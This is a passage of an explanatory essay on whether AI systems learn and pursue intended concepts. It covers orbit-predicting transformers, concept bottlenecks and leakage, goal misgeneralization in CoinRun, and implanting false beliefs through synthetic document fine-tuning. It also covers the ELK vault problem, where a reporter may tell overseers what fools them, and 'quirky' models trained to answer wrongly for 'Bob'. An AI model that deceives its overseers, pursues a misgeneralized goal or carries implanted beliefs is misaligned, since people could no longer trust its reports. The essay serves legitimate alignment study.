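In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training to try to get Newton's variables. They first found that the 7,000 bins made distances hard to learn. To an untrained network, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any two words, so it has to learn which positions are close together. The orbit transformer had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its symbols had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. This inaccuracy makes it harder for the network to learn a force that depends on distance.

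They therefore gave a new transformer the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. Given the last 100 positions, this transformer still didn't favour Newton's variables. A linear probe recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the transformer was given only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

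Suppose a planet was at position p₀ one time step ago and is at p₁ now. Without gravity, it would move the same distance again, to 2p₁ − p₀. With gravity, its next position is approximately 2p₁ − p₀ + a × t², where a is its acceleration (the force on it divided by its mass) and t is the length of the step. A network given only two positions has to work out a to predict the next one, but a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve instead.

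Liu and colleagues found that the Keplerian network predicted more accurately over many steps, because noise affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than it affects a force computed from two. Designers who chose the best predictor would therefore get Kepler's ontology. They could get Newton's by limiting what the network sees. However, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu (2026) concedes that such hard limits are undesirable where long-term consistency matters, as in video generation.

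Even the Newtonian network may not have learned all of Newton's theory of gravity. The strength of the central body's gravity was the same in every simulation, so force depended only on position and the network could compute it without representing mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, so we don't know whether their network would pass the inductive-bias probe.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and added training tasks. In one version, the transformer also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, its average squared position error fell from 0.86 to 0.14. But a version that had to predict a quantity that isn't conserved did better in two of the five runs, so it isn't clear how much the improvement depends on conservation.

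Another version used positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its representation of each body would change from one moment to the next. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit and compared the directions of its predicted forces with the true ones. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary transformer. A cosine of 1 means the direction is exactly right, and a constant error of 57 degrees would give 0.54. This is an improvement, but it comes from a single pretraining run. The true force also always points at the star, so predicting its direction correctly wouldn't show that the model had learned the inverse-square rule or the role of mass.

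### Whether separately trained networks agree

Two networks could learn the same theory even if it differs from the textbook one. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on the same problems from different random starting points and compared the theories they learned. As the training data covered more physical systems, the networks' theories tended to converge, though sometimes the networks formed groups with different theories.

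On textbook problems in mechanics, each network favoured one of two standard descriptions. In a *Lagrangian* description, a system's motion follows from a function of position and velocity, usually its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. A *Hamiltonian* description instead uses a function of position and momentum, usually the sum of the two energies. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, both imply that the acceleration is −kx/m, where x is the displacement. Physicists can translate between the two descriptions, so Quine would probably have counted them as one theory in two notations. On less standard problems, only the Lagrangian description still worked.

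This is some evidence that varied data push learners towards a shared ontology, but Fu and colleagues designed the networks around Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics. Agreement among learners that start with the same mathematical form is little evidence about whether learners without that form would agree.

### From watching orbits to changing them

Accurate prediction within a domain doesn't establish that a model uses the domain's accepted entities. AIXI-atomic showed this in theory, and the orbit experiments show it with real networks. This matters for goal binding because designers who wanted an agent to limit the force on a satellite might find that a Keplerian world model predicts the satellite's path very well but has no reliable variable for the force.

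Large agents may not have the same gap. The orbit transformer was small by current standards, and its data came from idealised simulations of a single kind of motion. Newton's concepts are useful largely because they also apply to tides, pendulums and falling objects, so training a network only on orbits does little to favour them over ellipses. Training on many kinds of motion would favour them more, as the convergence that Fu and colleagues found suggests.

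These networks were trained only on observations, whereas an agent also acts. A spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its old ellipse, so an agent that planned by extending that ellipse would miss its target. Predicting the new path requires something like force and mass, because the same thrust deflects a heavy spacecraft less than a light one. An experimenter could add spacecraft with randomly firing engines to the simulated solar systems, train a transformer on the new data, and run the inductive-bias probe again.

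## Experiments that build a chosen concept into a model

The networks trained on orbits were not given the concept of force and mostly failed to learn it. Designers who know which concept they want can supply it by building a place for it into the model or by training the model on examples chosen to teach it. A paperclip maximizer must represent paperclips, use that representation in its reasoning, and have the goal of making paperclips. A model can meet the first requirement without the second, or the first two without the third. Most experiments have tested only the first two.

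### Concept bottlenecks

Before giving an answer, a *concept bottleneck model* must describe its input in terms that people have chosen. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. A first network, g, turns the x-ray x into ten scores for features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs or a narrow gap in the joint. A second network, f, receives only those scores and predicts how severe the arthritis is, so the complete model is f(g(x)).

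Training needs x-rays on which radiologists have recorded both the features and the severity. The joint version of the method adjusts both networks together to minimize

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where y is the true severity, cⱼ is the true value of feature j, and each L measures the size of an error. The number λ sets how much errors about the features count. If λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network that can use its ten middle numbers for anything. If λ is very large, g concentrates on the features and f makes the best of its scores. Koh and colleagues also tried an independent version, which trains f on the radiologists' own values instead of g's scores.

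The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the joint model's typical error was 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. In a second test, with 200 species of bird and 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and an ordinary network 17.5%. Probes on the ordinary bird network got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. A network trained only to name birds evidently doesn't learn all of these attributes, or at least not in a form that a simple probe can detect.

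A user corrects the model by overwriting a score. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur, she enters the right value for that feature and f recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded values, and correcting two features reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent version improved the most when every feature was corrected, because f had learned from true values.

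Correcting the features changes the model's answer, which shows that the model uses them. A probe can't establish this. But the model may still misrepresent cause and effect. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score would still improve the prediction, but an agent that planned treatments with this model might drain the knee and expect the arthritis to disappear.

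The chosen concepts can also make a model rely less on accidental clues. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck model 48%. Many species have black wings, for example, so the bottleneck model had seen black wings against many backgrounds and was less likely to link them to a particular one.

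In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, which a classifier reads to name what is in the picture. When the experimenters added the top-ranked concept for the correct class to each caption, accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on pictures from the classes that the model most often got wrong. The gain is less impressive than it sounds because the added concept partly gave away the answer.

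### Leakage

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose two species of bird both have black wings and match on every other listed attribute. If g gives one species a black-wing score of 0.97 and the other 0.99, a person would read both scores as "black wings", but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that labels people in pictures as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the name helps it give the right label.

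Tests of concept accuracy can miss leakage, since both black-wing scores are correct. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore compares the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the two species are equally common, a prediction from their true attributes is only a guess and is right half the time. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has 40 percentage points of leakage.

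*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses another measure, the number of bits a score gives about the answer beyond what the true concept gives. For the two species, the true wing colour gives no information about the answer, but the scores 0.97 and 0.99 give one bit. A score may also leak information about other concepts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures separately.

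*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every score to yes or no before f receives it. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), yes-or-no concepts leak less but still leak. With 112 attributes, for example, a network could mark one wrongly for the first species and correctly for the second, with almost no loss of concept accuracy.

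Leakage can cause corrections to make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues gave errors about the x-ray features very little weight (λ = 0.01), replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. They attribute this to scores that no longer matched the features well. Correcting such scores removes extra information that f has come to depend on.

Leakage is also a problem for ontology restriction. If a designer tries to exclude people from an agent's ontology by leaving every psychological concept off the list, the permitted concepts could still carry the same information without anyone noticing. Editing the input, the second kind of intervention in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), could help detect this. If an experimenter repaints the wings in a photograph of a bird and the score for beak shape changes, that score contains information about something besides beak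 shape.

Incomplete lists of concepts encourage leakage. Ten features may be nearly enough to grade a knee, because doctors define the grades in terms of them, but nobody can list everything an agent needs to know about a city. Some designers therefore add a bypass that lets f see the input as well as the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* warns that removing such a bypass can make a model much less accurate. But with the bypass, the user can no longer be sure that changing a concept will have its full effect, because f may also be inferring that concept from the input.

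### Steerling

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model with a bottleneck of this kind. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and that users can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model runs. Every prediction must pass through a *concept module* made of concepts that people can understand, according to the company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. The company claims that the model performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that models of this type become both more capable and easier to interpret as they grow.

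Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* presents the concept module as having an advantage over probes, because if all of the information has to pass through the module, the network must use what is there. But the module also contains concepts that its designers didn't choose. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands that the company never explicitly trained the model to learn, including one for British spelling. Guide Labs' software documentation also lists a small correction term, which makes up for what the concepts fail to reproduce. Either these concepts or the correction term could act as a bypass, so the model might still be able to predict people after a user suppressed its concept of a person.

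A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's internal labels to match human ones could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on what it wrote. This objection is hard to maintain when suppressing a concept removes it from the text, as in Guide Labs' published examples. But Guide Labs chose those examples, and the release doesn't include the training code that others would need to repeat the work. If the claims hold up, Steerling represents its named concepts and uses them to predict text, but this wouldn't give it goals about the things those concepts stand for.

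### World models that people write

Designers can fix an agent's concepts most directly by writing the world model themselves. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, has a £59 million programme based on this idea, called *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA plans a language and platform for writing formal world models (mathematical descriptions of how a system behaves) and specifications (statements of which outcomes are acceptable). An AI could then propose a design with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple program could check the proof.

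Any valid proof has to use the concepts as the model's designers defined them, so the approach ensures that the concepts are both represented and used in reasoning, at least within the proof. The AI that writes the proof may still think in other terms and want other things, because the checker only limits which of its designs people accept. The proof also applies only to the model, so if the designers left something out, as the designers of AIXI-atomic left out the nucleus, the conclusion of a valid proof may not hold in the real world.

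The programme has changed since it began. Nora Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that the original version of early 2024 aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped a planned phase in which a dedicated team would have developed the necessary machine-learning abilities, because it now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of them soon. The agency moved its effort to the language and platform, and later announced that the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA says it is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove things about widely used software and hardware.

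Software suits this method unusually well because a program is written in a formal language that already defines every variable and instruction it can contain. Nobody has to decide what counts as memory to prove that a program never reads another program's memory. Proving that a robot never injures anyone, however, requires somebody to define a person and an injury and connect both definitions to the robot's cameras. The current projects may well make computers more secure, but they avoid this step, which is the hardest part of giving an agent an ontology.

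### Human categories for vision models

Training can also change how a network arranges concepts it already has. Most people asked to pick the odd one out of a dog, a fish and a car choose the car. Networks trained on photographs often group things by texture or background instead. In one network examined in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits.

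To predict a choice, they measure how similar the network's activations are for each pair of pictures and turn the three similarities, s₁, s₂ and s₃, into probabilities. The probability that the first pair belongs together is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃). For example, if the similarity is 2 for dog and fish and 0 for the other two pairs, the probability that the car is the odd one out is about 0.79.

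Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted a large vision model, the teacher, to match people's choices among pictures of 1,854 objects, including how divided people were. They did this by replacing each list of activations x with Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. They then used the teacher to label a very large number of new triples of pictures, and trained other networks to reproduce those labels. This let a modest amount of human data affect how the networks represented a much wider range of pictures.

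They tested the result on new judgments from 473 people. On triples from very different categories, where guessing scores 33%, the original networks agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of triples. After training, agreement rose to between 66% and 69%, higher than that of a single participant, who agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The trained networks were also more uncertain about the triples that people took longer to judge.

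The teacher's adjustment could only reweight and mix existing activations, so the original teacher must already have contained most of what it needed to match people's choices. Training made this more prominent, which still helped. When a simple classifier had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, it did better with the retrained networks in 32 of 40 comparisons. The method therefore produces a representation that other parts of a system can use, but these networks only classify pictures, so the experiment doesn't involve goals.

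The method also teaches similarity rather than definitions. An agent can know that a paperclip is more like a stapler than a banana without knowing whether a straightened paperclip still counts as a paperclip. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people in different cultures may judge similarity differently, and that their method ignores context. Whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat may depend on whether somebody is studying its ancestry or looking for a pet.

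### New words for a frozen model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught a new word to Gemma, a small language model. A language model first converts each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. The researchers added one embedding for the new word and adjusted nothing in the model except its numbers. Each training example contained a question, a request for an answer of the kind the new word describes, and a suitable response. If every response was a single sentence, the word came to mean something like "single-sentence".

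They measured success by how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples the new word closed. For single-sentence answers, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to nearly the 1.2 of the examples, closing 98% of the gap. The average across seven concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, was 92%. The lowest was 36%, for long answers. Gemma also did better with a prompt that combined the words for a short answer, an answer with many numbers, and an answer to which a stronger model would assign a high probability than it did with five examples.

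Gemma could often describe what a new word meant without having been trained on descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues tested these descriptions by replacing the word with them in the prompt. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonym closed only 39%. One supposed synonym for the word for single-sentence answers was "lack", which seemed to make no sense, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length to 15.8 sentences. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

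Some of the other odd synonyms may partly reflect the embedding that training started from. The word trained to produce wrong answers started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it after training were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word trained to produce short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact" and "precise" as synonyms. This possibility is a reason to test such descriptions before trusting them.

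Because the rest of the model never changes, a new word can only draw on abilities Gemma already has, so the method is closer to naming an existing concept than adding a new one. Gemma also can't write the new word, so it can't use the word when reasoning in text. Most of the tested concepts were styles of answer, which makes it hard to tell whether Gemma understands the concept or is just following an instruction. A model that gives flattering answers on request is pursuing flattery in a weak sense, but only until the next prompt.

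### Implanted beliefs

A designer might instead change what a model takes to be true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make language models believe false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Their most successful method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, has one model write 40,000 documents set in a world where the claim is true, including news stories, textbooks and scientific papers. Another model then trains on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

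A model could learn to repeat such a claim without believing it, so the researchers tested how deeply it held the belief. They first checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model's activations represented the claim in the same way as true statements.

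The trained models passed most of these tests when the claim was plausible. They wrote the false temperature into their work and often defended it in debate. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. Stating the claim in the prompt also affected the model's work, but the model tended to abandon the claim when someone challenged it. A method that edits particular facts in a model's parameters did poorly throughout.

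Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much harder to implant. One was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance reduces the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the false claims. It missed only those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five plausible claims about earlier events.

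The probe may have been detecting words for surprise rather than disbelief, since Slocum and colleagues found more of these words in the invented documents than in ordinary text. Their behavioural tests are better evidence that the models use an implanted claim in reasoning, because a model that merely associated "cake" with "450" would not allow for the extra wear on a bakery's ovens. Most work on concepts has not met a standard this high.

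But these experiments change beliefs about things already in the model's ontology, such as cakes, ovens and temperatures. The belief that dogs don't exist would contradict nearly everything the model had read about dogs, so trying to remove dogs from its ontology by implanting that belief would probably be closer to the gravity case than to the cake case. Slocum and colleagues say they tested isolated facts, not connected systems of belief or beliefs about what is good. An implanted belief can change how a model goes about baking a cake, but the goal of baking one still comes from the user.

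### The coin at the end of the level

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by rewarding it for certain results, but the agent may not learn to pursue the thing that was rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

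They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. To distinguish it from incompetence, they compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. Either the agent was trying to reach a particular square, or it was following a fixed policy with no goal. When an agent went to the square where its target used to be, its path was several million times more probable under the first explanation than under the second. When an agent got stuck, the probabilities were much closer, and the second explanation was better.

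The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's training fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end", just as every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue". The two parts of the agent's network learned different things. The *critic*, which estimates future reward, gave high values near the final wall whether or not a coin was visible. The *actor*, which chooses the moves, had learned to keep going right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, past the place the critic valued most.

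Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

A later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), helps show how a simple success rate can mislead. An agent trained with the coin always at the end still got 59% of randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent got 55.5%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. It hit coins that happened to be in its way and didn't turn back for the ones it missed.

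If the agent misses 41% of randomly placed coins, and 2% of the training levels have them, ignoring coins reduces its reward by 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8% of the total available. This small penalty was apparently enough to change the goal in a game with one obvious alternative. An agent in the real world would have many more possible substitutes for its intended goal, and its designers would have to think of each one to separate it from the goal during training.

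The CoinRun experiment doesn't establish that the agent knew what a coin was, though it is often treated as evidence that an agent can know this and not care about the coin. Nothing in the original training gave the agent a reason to represent the coin separately from the wall beside it, so its problem may have been loading as much as goal binding. An experimenter could separate the two by building a bottleneck with a labelled "coin" score into the agent and then training it with the coin always at the end of the level. The agent would certainly represent coins, but it could well ignore the score, because "go right" would earn just as much reward as "go to the coin".

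Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to a failure of binding alone. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect keys it didn't need. It could tell keys from chests, since it had to use one to open the other, but it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means of opening chests.

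### Mistaking what someone knows for what she wants

If designers can't reliably specify a goal, an agent might learn it by watching people. An agent using *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goals from her actions, assuming that she acts sensibly to achieve them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this inference fails when the agent is wrong about the person's concepts.

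In one example, Alice would rather get her coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked. So she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

The observer can avoid this mistake by considering Alice's preferences and her picture of the city together. Suppose it starts by assuming that she is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know about the shortcut or not. Her walk to the restaurant rules out only the case in which she prefers the bakery and knows about the shortcut. Three equally probable cases remain, and she prefers the restaurant in two of them, so the probability that she prefers it is 2/3 instead of 1. If she later chooses the bakery in a part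 of town where it has an ordinary entrance, the observer can conclude that she preferred it all along and hadn't known about the shortcut.

Rane and colleagues tested this in mazes with two goals and some passages that were easy to overlook. In the hardest case, a simulated walker overlooked the passages, so it reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only preferences confidently misidentified the preferred goal, while one that also inferred whether the walker understood the passages identified it correctly. Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70 got this case right, and 98 or 99 got each of the others right.

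They also apply a theorem from Viano and colleagues' *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021), which limits how much worse an observer can do if it ignores the person's concepts. The limit is γ × R × d / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward for a step, d measures how much the person's beliefs about the effects of her actions differ from the truth, and γ, which is less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 90 × R × d. The theorem is weaker evidence for the claim than the simulations, because it shows that the loss could be large but not that it is. For a passage that the walker wrongly thinks is solid, d has its maximum value of 2, so the limit is 180 × R, although no two plans can differ in value by more than 20 × R.

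The simulations are also very simple. The researchers specified in advance the one question the program had to consider, which was whether a walker understood the passages. A real observer would have to work out which of a person's many concepts might differ from its own. *Concept Alignment* (Rane et al., 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values.

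"Align" is slightly misleading for the maze, because the observer can keep its own map, which is the better one, and doesn't need to adopt the walker's concepts. It also needs to represent the walker's map separately, so that it can take Alice through the unlocked building to the bakery she wanted. An agent whose designers had kept human psychology out of its ontology couldn't do this, because it couldn't represent what Alice believed about the building.

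## Tests of whether a trained model has a given concept

Designers who have tried to load the concept of a paperclip into an agent, or to keep the concept of a person out, need a way to check whether they succeeded. Asking the agent isn't enough, because it may deny knowing something it uses all the time. Designers could instead try to read the answer from the agent's internal workings, but then they need to know that their reading is correct, even when nobody knows the right answer.

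### The diamond in the vault

In the example from Christiano and colleagues, the camera-predicting system controls a vault with a diamond inside. It searches through plans for operating the vault's defences, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out the plan whose predicted video people would like best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and the video would look just as good. The engineers therefore want a reporter they can ask whether the diamond is still in the room.

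Researchers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, so they let a weak AI, whose attempts at tampering are obvious, run the vault. Two different reporters would answer all of these questions correctly. The direct translator reports what the predictor's own variables imply about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The two disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and the training data contain no such cases because nobody could label them. If people mislabel some examples, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

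CoinRun had the same ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level, but the researchers could resolve it by moving the coin. To do the same here, the engineers would need cases in which they know where the diamond is and an observer doesn't. They could ask one person to operate the vault and try to fool another, then train the reporter on the operator's labels. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could simulate a more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a person might think of. Such a reporter would do well on the new training data and still fail when the AI exploited physics that no human understands.

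### Why a severe mismatch favours the wrong reporter

If training favors the simpler reporter, it will favor the direct translator only when the predictor's ontology is close enough to ours. If the predictor has a single variable for the diamond's location, the direct translator only has to look it up, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. The translator gets more complicated as the predictor's ontology gets further from ours. If the predictor models only fields, the translator needs rules for getting from fields to atoms, from atoms to solid objects, and from those to diamonds. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on how people think, so it becomes the simpler of the two when the mismatch is severe enough.

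A penalty on computation can fail for the same reason, since the translator may have to examine a large share of an enormous predictor to answer one question. Another idea is to penalise a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late, because it computes the finished video last. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief rigs the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody can tell. The predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he takes it, so a reporter that answers as early as possible will report that the diamond is safe even if the thief takes it.

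Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those that overcame every counterexample listed so far. It then published new counterexamples to the main types of winning proposal. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. A thief might hide the theft behind a screen showing a film of the untouched vault, and put the screen up faster at each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames of the video, the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed in the room, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. But a predictor might store its beliefs as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes what they represent.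 An honest reporter's answers would then jump as well.

These are worst cases, and the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that they may never arise in practice. They show that no known training method is guaranteed to produce the direct translator, which is much weaker than showing that ordinary training would produce the human simulator.

### Whether there is anything to translate

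The approach assumes that the predictor represents the diamond in some form. If the predictor were a giant table listing a video for every plan, nothing in it would correspond to the diamond, and there would be no natural difference between translating and simulating. Real predictors are much too small to be such tables, but one might still track individual atoms without ever grouping them into objects, even if grouping them would reduce its computation.

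A stronger assumption is that the predictor's representation is useful to it for roughly the same reasons that ours is useful to us. A harbour master could track a ship by radar or by its published timetable. Both normally give the right position, but if pirates seize the ship, the timetable will be wrong. A translator that relied on the predictor's equivalent of a timetable would pass every ordinary test but give wrong answers during a robbery.

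### An argument that safe extension proves too much

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could safely extend a concept from easy cases to hard ones. They imagine a method that takes a predictor and a finite set of correctly labelled easy cases, and returns a reporter that is guaranteed never to say the diamond is safe when it isn't, though it may say a safe diamond isn't safe. The reporter is also guaranteed to say "safe" correctly in at least one case outside the easy set. Engineers could add that case to the easy set and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. If they could always find a suitable predictor, the process would not stop until it produced a reporter that is right about every case.

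This seems too much to get from a few labelled videos, because extending a concept to strange cases often depends on what people want it for. If a machine replaced the diamond with its exact mirror image, the owner would still have a diamond. If a surgical robot did the same to a dog, the dog might look healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't digest ordinary food. Labelled examples of healthy dogs don't show that reflecting a dog is dangerous but turning it around is harmless. The proponents conclude that a method with both guarantees is probably impossible, though they admit they have no proof. They don't think this would stop people from understanding a particular network piece by piece.

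Critics have replied that a process can keep extending to new cases forever without reaching the difficult ones. For example, a program that classifies essays could extend itself by ignoring one blank space at the end of an essay, then two, then three, and so on, without ever classifying a harder essay. The proponents accept this and suggest requiring the method to solve some fixed share of the remaining cases.

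Critics also reply that repetition can't extract more information than the original labels contain, and that in practice guarantees hold only with some probability. If each extension has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance that a hundred extensions introduce none is about 37%. Proponents suggest training several reporters on different sensors and accepting only the cases on which they agree. Critics answer that the reporters could still make the same mistakes.

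It may also be unnecessary to settle every case. A system that guards a diamond can choose plans that leave it untouched in the vault, and the reporter can answer "unclear" about anything stranger. The proponents object that recognising which cases are unclear already requires knowing what people value. This is a good objection to a reporter meant to answer "unclear" only in the cases that matter, but a weaker one to a reporter that answers "unclear" about everything unfamiliar. The second kind of reporter would, however, reject many good plans.

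The argument makes a perfect guarantee look implausible, but engineers rarely have perfect guarantees. A reporter might still have a low error rate on cases harder than those it was trained on, and researchers can measure that rate.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the vault problem. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, the model was trained to label a sum correct for Bob only if the first digit of the total was one too high, as in 24 + 31 = 65. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve such tasks, which produced 96 models to examine.

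The probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. For Alice, the correct answer is always the same as the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that fits the training data could be detecting either one. The two can differ for Bob, so testing on his questions helps show which one the probe detects.

The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and one trained and tested on Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. The best method recovered 89% of the gap when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

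Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Results also varied by subject, with the best method recovering 92% of the gap for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere but only 40% for science questions. Some probes with random weights also did reasonably well once the researchers had chosen which end of the scale meant "true", so researchers need to compare a probe's success with that of random probes.

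One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It needs almost no labels, which should help in the vault, where the important cases have none. But when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the examples instead of just Alice's easy ones, the share of the gap it recovered fell from 54% to 15%.

They also tried to detect when the model was not giving its best answer, without working out what that answer was. Their detector learned the normal pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged large departures from it. It scored up to 0.95, on the same kind of measure, at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. In the vault, such an alarm might be enough to reject a plan.

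These results are encouraging, but the problem is much easier than the one that worries the Alignment Research Center. The models had learned about hemispheres and addition from human text, and brief fine-tuning then taught them to give Bob different answers. The experiment did nothing to make their concepts unlike ours. It therefore shows that a probe can often find a human concept when the model's output does not reveal it, but not that a probe could translate a concept humans lack.

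### Hidden words and activation readers

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One of their tools, the *logit lens*, shows which words the network would favour if its processing stopped at an earlier layer.

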